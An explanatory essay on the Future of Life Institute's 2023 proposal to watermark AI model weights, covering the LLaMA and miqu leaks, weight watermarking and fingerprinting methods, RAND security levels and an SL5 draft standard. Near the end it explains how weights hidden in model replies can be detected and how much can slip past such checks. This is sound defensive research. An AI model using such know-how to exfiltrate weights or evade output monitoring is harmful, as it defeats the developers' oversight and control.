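# The Future of Life Institute's 2023 Proposal to Prevent and Trace Leaks of AI Model Weights

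## What the 2023 brief proposed, and the leak behind it

The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) makes seven recommendations to governments on the risks of advanced AI. The institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014, published the policy brief on 12 April 2023 and last revised it on 19 April. The fifth recommendation is to "Introduce measures to prevent and track AI model leaks". The only measure FLI asks for there is a legal duty to watermark AI models, so that a developer who finds a leaked copy can work out who leaked it and take them to court.

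FLI was concerned with leaks of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A large language model has billions of them. After training, the weights more or less are the model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. Holders of a copy can also alter the model or train it further, and *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a paper on watermarking, points out that they can bypass any controls the owner built into its own service. A company that offers its model over the internet can close a customer's account, but it can't disable a copy on someone else's disk. Deleting one copy achieves little, because each copy can be used to make more.

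Model weights can leak in two ways. In a redistribution leak, someone who received a copy with permission, such as an approved researcher or a paying customer, passes it on without permission. In exfiltration, an intruder or an insider takes the weights from the systems of the developer or a company that hosts them. These leaks need different defenses, because tighter security can't stop a researcher who already has the file from sharing it, and labeling that copy with the researcher's name doesn't help when an intruder takes the developer's own copy.

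Unauthorised use of a model is less serious than either, because the owner can still end it. In April 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that a group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had restricted to some 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of entry through an outside vendor's environment. The group had access to the model, not possession of its weights, but the explanation that David Lindner, a security executive, gave the magazine also applies to weights. He said thousands of people across those companies probably had access, which he thought made a leak nearly inevitable.

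### The LLaMA leak

FLI's example was LLaMA, a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered the models under a noncommercial licence to researchers whom it would approve case by case. Meta had reason to be cautious, because three months earlier it had released a model called Galactica to everyone, then shut it down after three days of criticism over its false answers, as Goldman (2024) recounts in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*. It is unclear how strictly Meta vetted the LLaMA applicants. The Decoder relayed Reddit comments that Meta asked few questions, but these are weak evidence.

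On 3 March someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. People who download a torrent also supply the file to others, so there is no single server to shut down. The engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with the ones Meta had distributed and found that they matched.

The fullest first-hand account of the next few days comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, who posted an interview transcript under the name shawwn (2023). Presser started downloading the torrent, grew impatient, looked through the partial download and found a working link to Meta's own servers, which the leaker had apparently included by accident. Presser told everyone about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Ninety minutes later Presser had a complete mirror running on a cloud service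 that doesn't charge for outgoing traffic, and assumed that thousands of people then used it.

Meta responded calmly in public, telling Vice (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that some people had tried to get around the approval process and that it stood by its way of releasing models to researchers. It also began sending takedown requests. One of these, Meta (2023), went to the code-hosting site GitHub on 20 March and named Presser's download script. GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories, the original and its copies. The request was a copyright complaint about people who were spreading the model further and was not aimed at whoever had leaked it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the attempt to keep LLaMA closed had "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

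The Future of Life Institute wrote in April that Meta had so far "been unable to determine who leaked the model". A press report from the first days after the leak suggests that Meta may have had a way to find out. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, the leaker had left in the files a unique identifier code meant for tracking leakers, though the magazine saw no sign that Meta had acted on it.

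Presser's account mostly reconciles the two. The "identifier" was very probably the stray download link. Presser supposed that Meta had generated a separate link for each approved applicant, and expected the company to go down its list until it found the one in the torrent. If so, Meta could have had an applicant's name within days. This is plausible, but it is an outsider's unconfirmed guess about Meta's procedure, and the name would not prove who posted the file, since the applicant may have shared the link or given a false name. The claim that Meta could not find the leaker is no better supported. FLI's only footnote on the leak cites the Vice report, which doesn't mention a failed search, and Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from. None of these accounts names a leaker or mentions any action against one.

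FLI offered LLaMA as an example of a leak that the developer could not trace. If Meta did have a usable trace and did not pursue it, then being unable to identify the leaker was not the problem. But the trace existed only because the leaker was careless. A more careful one would have removed it by deleting one small file, whereas a mark inside the weights is copied along with them, which is probably the best argument for FLI's idea.

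### The text of recommendation 5

FLI had raised the issue of model leaks before the brief. On 22 March 2023 it published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also called for rules that included watermarking, "to help distinguish real from synthetic and to track model leaks". FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

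That phrase conflates two largely unrelated techniques that are both called watermarking. An output watermark is a signal in the text or images a model produces that helps a reader tell that a machine made them. A weight watermark is an identifier that the developer puts into the model itself to recognise a copy later. FLI's brief treated the two separately, with a fifth recommendation devoted to leaks and a seventh that covered the labelling of AI-generated content.

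The argument of the fifth is three paragraphs long and goes roughly as follows.

1. Companies may lack sufficient incentive to protect their models, and their cyberdefences are often inadequate.
2. LLaMA shows that the resulting leaks really happen.
3. A watermark makes the leaker identifiable. The developer can insert it directly into the model's parameters (another word for weights), or train the model to react in a set way to particular trigger data.
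4. Once the leaker is identifiable, legal action becomes possible, and for this reason the watermark gives "effective protection" against theft and illegitimate redistribution.
5. Governments should therefore mandate watermarking for AI models.

Preventing leaks depends entirely on the fourth step, which relies on deterrence, though FLI does not say so. A watermark does not stop anyone from copying a file. It can only make people less willing to, if they believe that the developer will find the mark, trace it to them and sue.

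The argument has other problems. Its first premise concerns weak cyberdefence, but the recommendation would do nothing to strengthen it, since FLI asks for no access controls, no security standard and no limit on who may receive weights. The LLaMA example does not fit that premise either, because Meta was sending the model out and nobody had to break in to get it. And if companies care too little about their models to guard them, it is odd to rely on the same companies to investigate leaks and bring lawsuits, which also cost money and come after the damage is done.

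Another difficulty is that the brief does not require the mark to show who received each copy. FLI compares the mark to the logos that broadcasters and publishers put on videos and images, but a logo identifies only the owner, not the subscriber who passed the picture on. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) makes this objection to ordinary ownership marks, which can prove that a copy belongs to the vendor and that there has been an infringement, but not which licensee was responsible. To get the "identifiable leakers" of FLI's argument, a developer would have to give every recipient a differently marked copy and record who got which. As written, the mandate would be satisfied by one mark common to all copies. Such a mark would not have helped with LLaMA, since everybody knew whose model it was.

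FLI also leaves out most of what a legislator would need, including which models the duty covers, who holds the secret keys for reading the marks, who checks that a mark is present and still works, and what the penalty is for a developer who does not comply. FLI is more exact about the audits in its first recommendation, where it describes the kinds of model in question and asks for accredited third-party auditors, with certification as a condition of deployment. Those audits might have been a natural place for a security requirement, but the risks FLI names there are weaponisation and unethical behaviour, and it does not mention how well the developer guards the weights. The fourth recommendation, on strict liability for harm, could in principle give companies a reason to prevent leaks, but FLI does not say whether it covers harm done with a leaked copy. Security became a separate demand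 only later, when *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), FLI's look back after a year, called for "robust cybersecurity standards".

Two US senators addressed prevention more directly within two months of the brief. On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what safeguards it had put in place against the model's public spread, and what it had done since to track distribution. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an online interface, or in a restricted environment of its own, instead of giving them the weights. Researchers would then have had no copy of the weights to leak, though this would have somewhat hindered those who need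 to look inside a model.

### A watermarked leak: miqu

A leak in January 2024 seems a good test of FLI's argument. On or about 28 January, a user called "Miqu Dev" put a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. The model did strikingly well on benchmarks, and people began to suspect that it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed this. VentureBeat reported that he wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old Mistral model. Quantising a model means rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper machines.

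Mensch did not say that the watermark led Mistral to the leaker, an employee of one of its customers, or explain whether the watermark differed from customer to customer. Mistral had only "a few selected customers" for the model, so it might have found the employee by asking around, or the employee might have confessed. The watermark may have helped trace the leak, but the episode does not demonstrate that it did.

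No legal action has been reported. Mensch did not ask for the files to be taken down, and he left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* took this as a joke and inferred that the company had no plans to remove the model. Mistral may have dealt with its customer in private. It also had reason to be lenient, since it gave away other models and this one was old. Still, potential leakers would have learned that someone could leak a watermarked model and get a good-humoured response from the chief executive.

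Removal would have been hard in any case. When a user asked Hugging Face to take the model down, in a discussion thread titled *Ethical issue(s)*, others replied that they would upload it again or put it on a torrent. One added that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak of the first LLaMA.

### Open models and the case for control

That last remark contains an objection to the whole project, because many developers publish their weights on purpose, and there is no leak to trace when everyone has permission to hold a copy. Meta itself published weights this way on 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, when it released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. The licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so some illegitimate use remained possible in theory, but for nearly everyone else there would have been no leak for a watermark to reveal.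 FLI's mandate covers "AI models" with no exception for such releases, and FLI gives no reason to include them.

A stronger form of the claim is that the leak did good. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Goldman that demand for the leaked model surprised the company's leaders. He said that people wrote in urging them to open it up, and that Meta held weekly meetings on the question until Zuckerberg decided in favour. By November 2024 people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times from sites such as Hugging Face. LeCun is not a neutral witness, since he had argued for open research long before the leak, and Meta might have opened Llama 2 without it. But outsiders clearly did use the models. The predicted harm was slower to appear. The Verge quoted the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who in March 2023 could find no documented cases of the wave of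 malicious use that others had forecast for language models.

Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and favours sharing models, told the same reporters that the leak would damage trust between companies and academics and make it harder for people to release things. A personal mark in each copy might appeal to someone with that worry, because a company that can hold recipients to their word has less reason to refuse them the weights.

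Supporters of control usually reply that the answer depends on the model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the capabilities of these systems were broadly unknown, but he took this as a reason for caution. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes him as writing that the more models are in circulation, "the more you're rolling the dice" on someone finding a truly dangerous feature in one of them. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a large funder of AI safety work, told Goldman that open language models were acceptable but that releasing "ever more powerful versions" was not. On this view, the mild aftermath of LLaMA, a model roughly on a par with GPT-3, is poor evidence of what would happen if a much stronger model leaked. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta, when it launched Llama 2, argued that wide access makes models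 safer because more people test them and find the faults. That argument works best for faults someone can still correct, and the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law had already observed that an open model, once out, stays available to bad actors.

The reply seems right, if limited, and it would give FLI's mandate the threshold it lacks by requiring marks only on models whose spread would be dangerous. It also makes prevention more central to the argument. If the fear is of a dangerous capability in copies that nobody can recall, finding the leaker afterwards helps only to the extent that the prospect of being caught deters leaks, and there is no public record that whoever leaked LLaMA or miqu was penalized.

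## How a watermark in the weights traces a copy, and where it fails

A recipient who leaks the weights has reason to fear being caught only if the watermark survives whatever people do to the file and the developer can later find a copy and read the mark. Researchers have worked on such watermarks since about 2017, at first mostly with small image classifiers. Methods practical for models of LLaMA's size came mostly after FLI's brief.

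The watermarks that get into the news are usually output watermarks, which can't trace a copy of a model. In August 2026 Anthropic announced one for text from its new Claude models. According to Intellectual Property & Technology Blog's *The Ghost in the Text*, the signal lies in the statistics of small, repeated word choices. Detecting it gives limited information about the text, and CREATe, a copyright research centre, quotes Anthropic's caution that a detected mark "is not fully conclusive". It does not show who holds a copy of the model. Output watermarks are often not in the weights at all, because the software that picks each word adds them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, note that people who run an open model themselves can bypass that step. Someone running a leaked model could do the same.

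Liu and colleagues also distinguish watermarks, which someone adds on purpose, from fingerprints, which are traits a model already has. Researchers use the terms inconsistently and have published much the same technique as both "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking". The distinction matters for leaks because every copy of a model has the same fingerprint, so a fingerprint can connect a leaked file with a developer but not with the recipient who leaked it.

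### The two methods FLI names

FLI mentions two ways of marking a model, and cites for them Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*. One is to write information into the parameters. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a single number, the loss, which measures the model's errors on its task. In the earliest scheme that Boenisch describes as explicit watermarking, from 2017, the developer adds a second term:

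total loss = task loss + λ × mark loss

The mark loss is low when certain weights, combined with a secret key, produce the bit string the developer wants to store. The factor λ sets how strongly training favors that string. The developer reads the mark by applying the key to a suspect model's weights. This is called white-box checking, and it requires access to those weights.

The other method is to train the model on trigger data, a set of odd inputs with answers that no ordinary model would give. One scheme used abstract colour images with random labels. The developer later puts the same inputs to a suspect model and counts the expected answers. This black-box check works through an ordinary online interface, but the developer has to decide how many expected answers are enough to identify a copy. A higher threshold makes the developer less likely to accuse someone whose model is merely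 similar, but more likely to miss a copy that someone has altered. Each check also reveals the triggers to whoever runs the suspect model, so the developer can't reuse them indefinitely.

Trigger marks in language models have also proved fragile. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier marks on two Llama models. Both worked at least 90% of the time at first, but fell to 0% after ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) on any of three public datasets. On a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, one of the marks partly survived, working 12.5% to 87.5% of the time.

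*KinGuard* replaces the triggers with a private set of stories about two invented families and tests whether the suspect model can continue them. This mark lasted better than the triggers, but its scores are on a different scale, on which 50% is chance. Its lowest score was 62%, after fine-tuning, and a model with no mark scored 55%, so in that case there was little left to detect.

Stranger triggers can last longer, but they are easier for a filter to spot. Xu, Han and Xing (2025) try to avoid this trade-off in *EverTracer* by training the model on ordinary news text and later testing whether a suspect model has memorised the passages. The test needs the probabilities the suspect model assigns to words, as well as its answers.

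Only two of the 18 schemes in Boenisch's tables give each copy its own mark, which a developer needs to trace a leaker. The review covers networks that sort inputs into classes. Boenisch notes that researchers had tested most schemes on small datasets and that it was unclear whether the schemes would scale. FLI's one technical source therefore gave little reason to think a developer could individually mark many copies of a large language model.

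### A different but equivalent copy for each recipient

Later in 2023, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues at Meta and the French institute Inria published a method that does this without any training, in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*. The method is meant to help a provider that gives a model to many users find out which of them leaked it, a problem Meta had faced that March. They tested it on LLaMA.

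The method relies on the fact that one model can be written down in many ways. Take a layer with two neurons and a single input. One neuron multiplies the input by 2 and the other by 3, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The next layer multiplies the two results by 5 and −1 and adds them up. The provider can store the neurons in either order:

| Copy | Weights going in | Weights coming out | Output when the input is 1 |
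|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3 | 5, −1 | 2×5 + 3×(−1) = 7 |
| Reordered | 3, 2 | −1, 5 | 3×(−1) + 2×5 = 7 |

The outputs agree for every input because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. The outgoing weights have to move with the incoming ones. If they stayed where they were, the output would be 3×5 + 2×(−1) = 13. When both move, the two files contain different sequences of numbers but behave identically, so one order can stand for 0 and the other for 1.

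A real layer has thousands of neurons and an astronomical number of possible orders. The provider picks a few at random and numbers them. With 16 orders to choose from, each choice stores 4 bits, since 2⁴ = 16. The example in the paper is a model with 32 layers and two such choices in each, one in the attention block, which relates the words of a passage to one another, and one in the feed-forward block, which resembles the layer above. The identifier then has

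2 choices × 32 layers × 4 bits = 256 bits,

enough for about 10⁷⁷ distinct copies. Fernandez and colleagues also describe changes other than reordering, such as scaling numbers up in one place and back down in the next, and a provider can combine them.

To read the mark, the provider needs both the original weights and the suspect ones. It applies each of the 16 orders to a block of the original and measures how far the result is from the same block in the suspect file. The order that gives the closest result encodes 4 bits of the identifier, and the provider repeats this for every block. It then compares the identifier with that of every copy it has handed out, and declares a match if the number of pieces that differ is below a fixed limit.

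This tolerance for errors lets the provider recognise a damaged copy with very little risk of a false match. The experiments used 256 orders per choice instead of 16, so each choice stored one byte (8 bits), and the smallest LLaMA model held 64 bytes. Even if only 8 of the 64 bytes are right, the chance that an unrelated model would match as well is about one in a hundred million.

Using reordering alone, Fernandez and colleagues recovered every byte of the watermark after fine-tuning and after pruning that set half the weights to zero. After they rounded the weights to 3 bits, a quick reading of only 100 rows of each matrix recovered 72% of the bytes, and a full reading, which takes about 20 minutes, recovered them all. Rounding, or quantisation, is a realistic test because the miqu files were quantised when they leaked. The figures are averages over 100 marked models, except the fine-tuning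 result, which comes from one.

Inserting the mark also takes little computation. It took 3.5 seconds for the smallest model and 37.1 seconds for one with 70 billion parameters, without a graphics processor. In practice the marked copies do not behave exactly like the original, because computers store weights with limited precision, but only 0.2% of the predicted tokens (words or pieces of words) differed.

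These tests cover changes a recipient might make to a model for ordinary reasons, not deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Fernandez and colleagues admit that if the provider can write the identity into the model without making it perform worse, a recipient who knows the method may be able to erase it without making it perform worse either. The provider could still show that the file was an unauthorised copy of its model, but not whose copy it had been.

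A legal mandate might make this worse. According to Boenisch, an attacker who knows the marking scheme is stronger, and if a law prescribed a standard method, every recipient could look it up.

### Recipients who pool their copies

Individual marks have a weakness that a single shared mark doesn't. Recipients can compare their copies to see where the files differ, and may be able to combine them into one that can't be traced to anyone. The individual marks that film studios put in the copies they send out are a closer parallel than the company logos in FLI's brief. Fernandez (2025) writes in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* that studios can trace a leaked film to a particular copy and so to its recipient.

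Fernandez and colleagues at Meta and Inria expected pooling to be hard with their scheme, because two copies that the provider has altered in several ways differ almost everywhere. But in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), Guo, Zhu and colleagues at the computer maker Lenovo rate the scheme as unable to resist pooling and its identity information as easy to erase.

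Their alternative marks the embedding table, where a model stores a list of numbers for each token. Each user has a secret key and a different set of marked positions. The developer adjusts the numbers at those positions so that the result of a calculation involving the key and some stable features of the model is close to zero. The developer also adds random noise to the rest of the table, so that comparing two copies shows differences everywhere and doesn't reveal the marks. If several users have merged their copies, reading the watermark is supposed to identify at least one of them.

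Guo and colleagues report that the scheme withstood every attack they tried, including pooling, on three models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. That is encouraging, but they tested their own design against attacks they chose. They also assume that attackers never obtain the original, unmarked weights, which is reasonable for a closed model as long as nobody steals the developer's own copy.

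### Marking the developer's own copy

An intruder who steals that copy was never on a list of recipients. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) proposes a forensic watermark for this case. Its 128-bit payload records the exact time and the origin of the copy, such as the data centre or server that held it. If the weights turn up later, the developer can work out where and when the theft happened, and which defences to fix.

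The payload first goes through an error-correcting code, which adds spare bits so that the developer can recover the payload even if some bits are wrong. The method then spreads the bits over randomly chosen weights of a layer as very small changes, in a direction that further training is less likely to disturb. Computing the mark took 0.1 seconds on one graphics processor, with the weights and data already loaded, so a developer could probably add a fresh mark each time it put the model on another server. The recorded time would be useful only if the developer did this or something similar.

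Brown and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the stored bits came out wrong, and after error correction they recovered the whole payload. But 1.2 million tokens is only the length of about ten novels, and a thief might train the model on far more. They also marked just one layer, assuming others would behave similarly, and did not test the mark against deliberate attempts to remove it.

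### Fingerprints and the Pangu dispute

A developer that put no mark in its model can still look for a fingerprint. The best-known recent attempt concerns Pangu Pro MoE, a model from the Chinese company Huawei. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), by Yoon, Chun and colleagues writing as the "Honest AGI Community", concluded that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B rather than training it from scratch.

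The attention block of each layer contains four large matrices of weights. For each matrix, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights are spread around their average. Plotting this value for one type of matrix across all the layers gives a curve, so every model has four curves. The researchers put the curves on a common scale and correlated those of different models. A correlation of 1 would mean two curves had an identical shape. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

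Yoon and colleagues also checked the method on models whose origins are public. The curves of a Llama model barely changed when the chip company Nvidia fine-tuned it. The curves of a small Qwen model stayed similar even after its developers converted it into a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. Yoon and colleagues suspect Huawei of a similar conversion.

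Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation in July 2025. It said it had not made the model by further training another company's model and had complied with the licences of the open-source code it used.

The correlation is suggestive but not conclusive. A dozen models is a small sample for judging how often unrelated models would score as high, and some pairs within the Qwen family scored as low as 0.4, so the measure tracks relatedness only loosely. A confirmed match would not have revealed a leak either, because Alibaba had already published the weights of Qwen2.5-14B. The dispute was about whether Huawei had described its own work honestly.

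### "Effective protection against stealing"

FLI claims that watermarking gives "effective protection against stealing, illegitimate redistribution and unauthorized application". This closely follows the abstract of Boenisch's review, which lists the same threats in the same order and says that watermarking "offers protection" against them. FLI added the word "effective". Boenisch is more careful later in the review, where the largest limitation of watermarking is said to be that it is a passive defence, because the schemes "cannot prevent theft, but only detect it afterwards".

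Even detection depends on what the thief does next. Boenisch thinks that someone who uses a stolen model in secret has a good chance of never being discovered. The marks that did best after fine-tuning, those of Fernandez and colleagues and of Brown and colleagues, can be checked only with the suspect weights. The owner can get these if the leaker posts them on a public site, as happened with LLaMA and miqu. But a company that sold access to a stolen model through an online service would keep the weights to itself, and the owner might need a court order to examine them. The owner could test for a trigger mark without the weights, but in the *KinGuard* tests those were the marks that ordinary fine-tuning wiped out.

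A mark that the developer reads successfully identifies the copy but not the person responsible for the leak. The recipient may be a company where hundreds of employees could open the file, or it may itself have been hacked. A server's name and a time narrow the search for an intruder but don't identify the intruder. To take the legal action FLI has in mind, the developer would also have to convince a court that the mark is its own. Boenisch warns that a thief can sometimes add a second mark or claim to find one, leaving an outsider unable to tell who marked the model first. Tying the mark to the owner's digital signature helps with this.

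A watermark comes closest to the "protection" FLI describes when a recipient publicly releases a copy and either doesn't know how the mark works or doesn't bother to remove it. The developer then has a good chance of learning whose copy it was, and that prospect may deter some people from leaking. If an intruder steals the weights, the mark can at most give the developer a place to start investigating, which is too little to call protection.

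## How later security standards try to keep weights from leaving

In May 2024, RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, the fullest early attempt to set out the preventive measures missing from FLI's brief. RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly, citing news stories about LLaMA and miqu. It advised developers and did not cover what governments should do.

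RAND focused on the weights for two reasons. First, a thief who steals them avoids nearly all the expense of making a model. By the estimates RAND used, GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Second, weights are easier to guard than a company's other secrets. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, so moving them takes time and may be noticed, and most people who work with the model never need to read the whole file.

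### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at the leading AI companies and US national security personnel. It listed 38 ways to gain access to the weights, from guessing passwords and exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and military takeover, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. The experts estimated how feasible it would be for each class to use each method against an average technology company, on a scale of 1 to 5.

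RAND based the five security levels on these scores. Each defence belongs in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it counters, and each level includes everything in the levels below it. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker and higher for the strongest two, so a company needs defences against these methods only at the top levels. RAND adjusted the lists of defences in further rounds with the experts.

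| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive files; basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; monitoring of all copies on the company network; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive actions; decoys that expose intruders |
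| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of output; confidential computing, which shields data even while a chip is using it; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers of security |

RAND's security levels don't address insider threats until SL3, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. A developer could therefore fully meet SL2 and still lose its weights to a resentful engineer.

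Meta's handling of LLaMA would not have met even RAND's first level, whose measures include keeping sensitive data inside the company. Keeping weights in-house is the obvious way to stop them from being leaked by someone given access to them, as the senators' letter to Meta implied, but it doesn't suit every business. RAND also considers models that another organisation runs on its own machines, as Mistral's early customer apparently did. It leaves out models that a developer has published, an exception that FLI's mandate did not make.

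The levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the bottom of the scale than the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND says the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They are good evidence of what specialists would want a developer to do, but weaker evidence that following them all would protect a developer from a foreign intelligence service.

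None of RAND's five benchmark tables includes a weight watermark. The closest item is the SL2 rule about monitoring copies, which covers them only while they are on the company's network. The study's scope didn't include what to do after a theft, so the omission doesn't mean that RAND considered watermarks and rejected them.

### The draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was out of reach because some of the equipment did not exist and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the task force's preliminary draft, version 0.1, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They consulted security staff from leading AI companies and acknowledge contributions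 from senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

These standards assume an attacker equivalent to a thousand people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and can use a state's infrastructure.

Thiergart and colleagues propose defending against this attacker with a network that has no connection to the outside world. It can span several sites, joined by encrypted links, and every site must follow rules based on those for US government rooms that hold secret intelligence. The network contains "Weight Enclaves", each occupying a single building, which are the only places where machines may handle the protected weights directly. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, so researchers run experiments elsewhere on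 the isolated network, where the rules are looser.

The public can't use a model isolated in this way. Thiergart and colleagues expect the main user to be a company close to automating its own AI research, which would gain more from using the model internally than from selling access to it. A developer that also wanted to sell access would need a second system, which the draft does not describe.

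A hardware limit restricts how much data can leave an enclave. It is meant to make copying the weights out take too long to be useful, even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the intruder. This works only if the model is much larger than the outputs the company needs to send out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping those outputs small, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. Anything over the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

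The draft also sets rules to stop people from carrying the weights out. Two authorised people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian from the most heavily vetted group of staff. Two authorised people must also be present in the secure areas at all times, and everyone outside that group needs an escort. A would-be thief therefore has to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague.

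Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several open questions. They doubt that private background checks can match government ones, and ask whether the state will have to be involved. They don't know whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state attacker. If the links can't, training one model across several sites may become impractical. They are also unsure whether suitable chips will arrive in time, and whether a company's own security chief can credibly certify its buildings. The size of the outbound limit is also an open question, although much depends on it.

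The draft doesn't include a weight watermark either. The omission is weak evidence against watermarking, because version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, while watermarking a model can take under a minute. Still, by March 2026 neither of the main technical accounts of how to protect weights had listed watermarking, the one measure FLI wanted governments to require.

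### The arithmetic of an outbound limit

A simple sum gives the time an intruder would need to send a model out over the network:

days = size of the weights ÷ (data sent out per day × share the intruder can use)

The share matters because most of what leaves a working system is ordinary traffic. An intruder who wants to stay hidden can use only part of it. For weights of 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), the sum gives:

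| Data sent out per day | Share the intruder can use | Days to remove 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 100% | 1 |
| 10 GB | 100% | 100 |
| 1 TB | 0.5% | 200 |
| 10 GB | 0.5% | 20,000 (about 55 years) |

The 10 GB limit is only an illustration, but it shows that a developer can gain time in two ways, by sending out less data or by leaving less room to hide anything in it, and that the gains multiply. An internal research system might be able to operate within 10 GB a day. A popular online service sends out far more, so its developer has to focus mainly on reducing the share of output that could hide weights. This difference may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it.

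These figures are easy to overstate. An intruder could compress the weights, and a tenfold reduction would cut 200 days to 20. If a company keeps copies in several enclaves, an intruder who has broken into all of them could take a different part from each. The value of the delay also depends on the threat. A rival might have little use for a commercial model that is 200 days old, but FLI was worried about dangerous capabilities, and a model that has them may be just as dangerous when the last piece arrives.

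### Checking what the model sends out

The 0.5% in the table comes from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). They consider an intruder who controls a server running the model and hides pieces of the weights in its replies to users. These replies may look normal, so filters that search for strange output can miss them.

The developer can detect data hidden in a model's replies because it can work out what the model should have written. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, but the computer generates the random numbers from a starting number called a seed. If the developer logs the prompt, the reply and the seed, a second, trusted server can repeat the calculation and compare the results. Someone who hides data in a reply has to change some of its tokens, and the changed tokens won't match the server's.

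Honest replies don't match perfectly either, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. This changes the rounding and occasionally changes which token the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues therefore score each token by how likely the model was to produce it from that seed, allowing for these small errors, and treat tokens with low scores as suspicious.

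Checking a reply takes less compute than writing it, because the trusted server can process the finished text in one pass instead of token by token. The server doesn't need to check every reply. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The intruder must not be able to predict which replies the server will pick.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, they calculated that an intruder could pass the check only by sending less than 0.5% of the information that would otherwise fit in the replies. The percentage is apparently a share of the tokens' maximum capacity, about 16 bits each, which would leave about 0.08 bits per token. This is an upper bound, and they expect real leaks to be slower.

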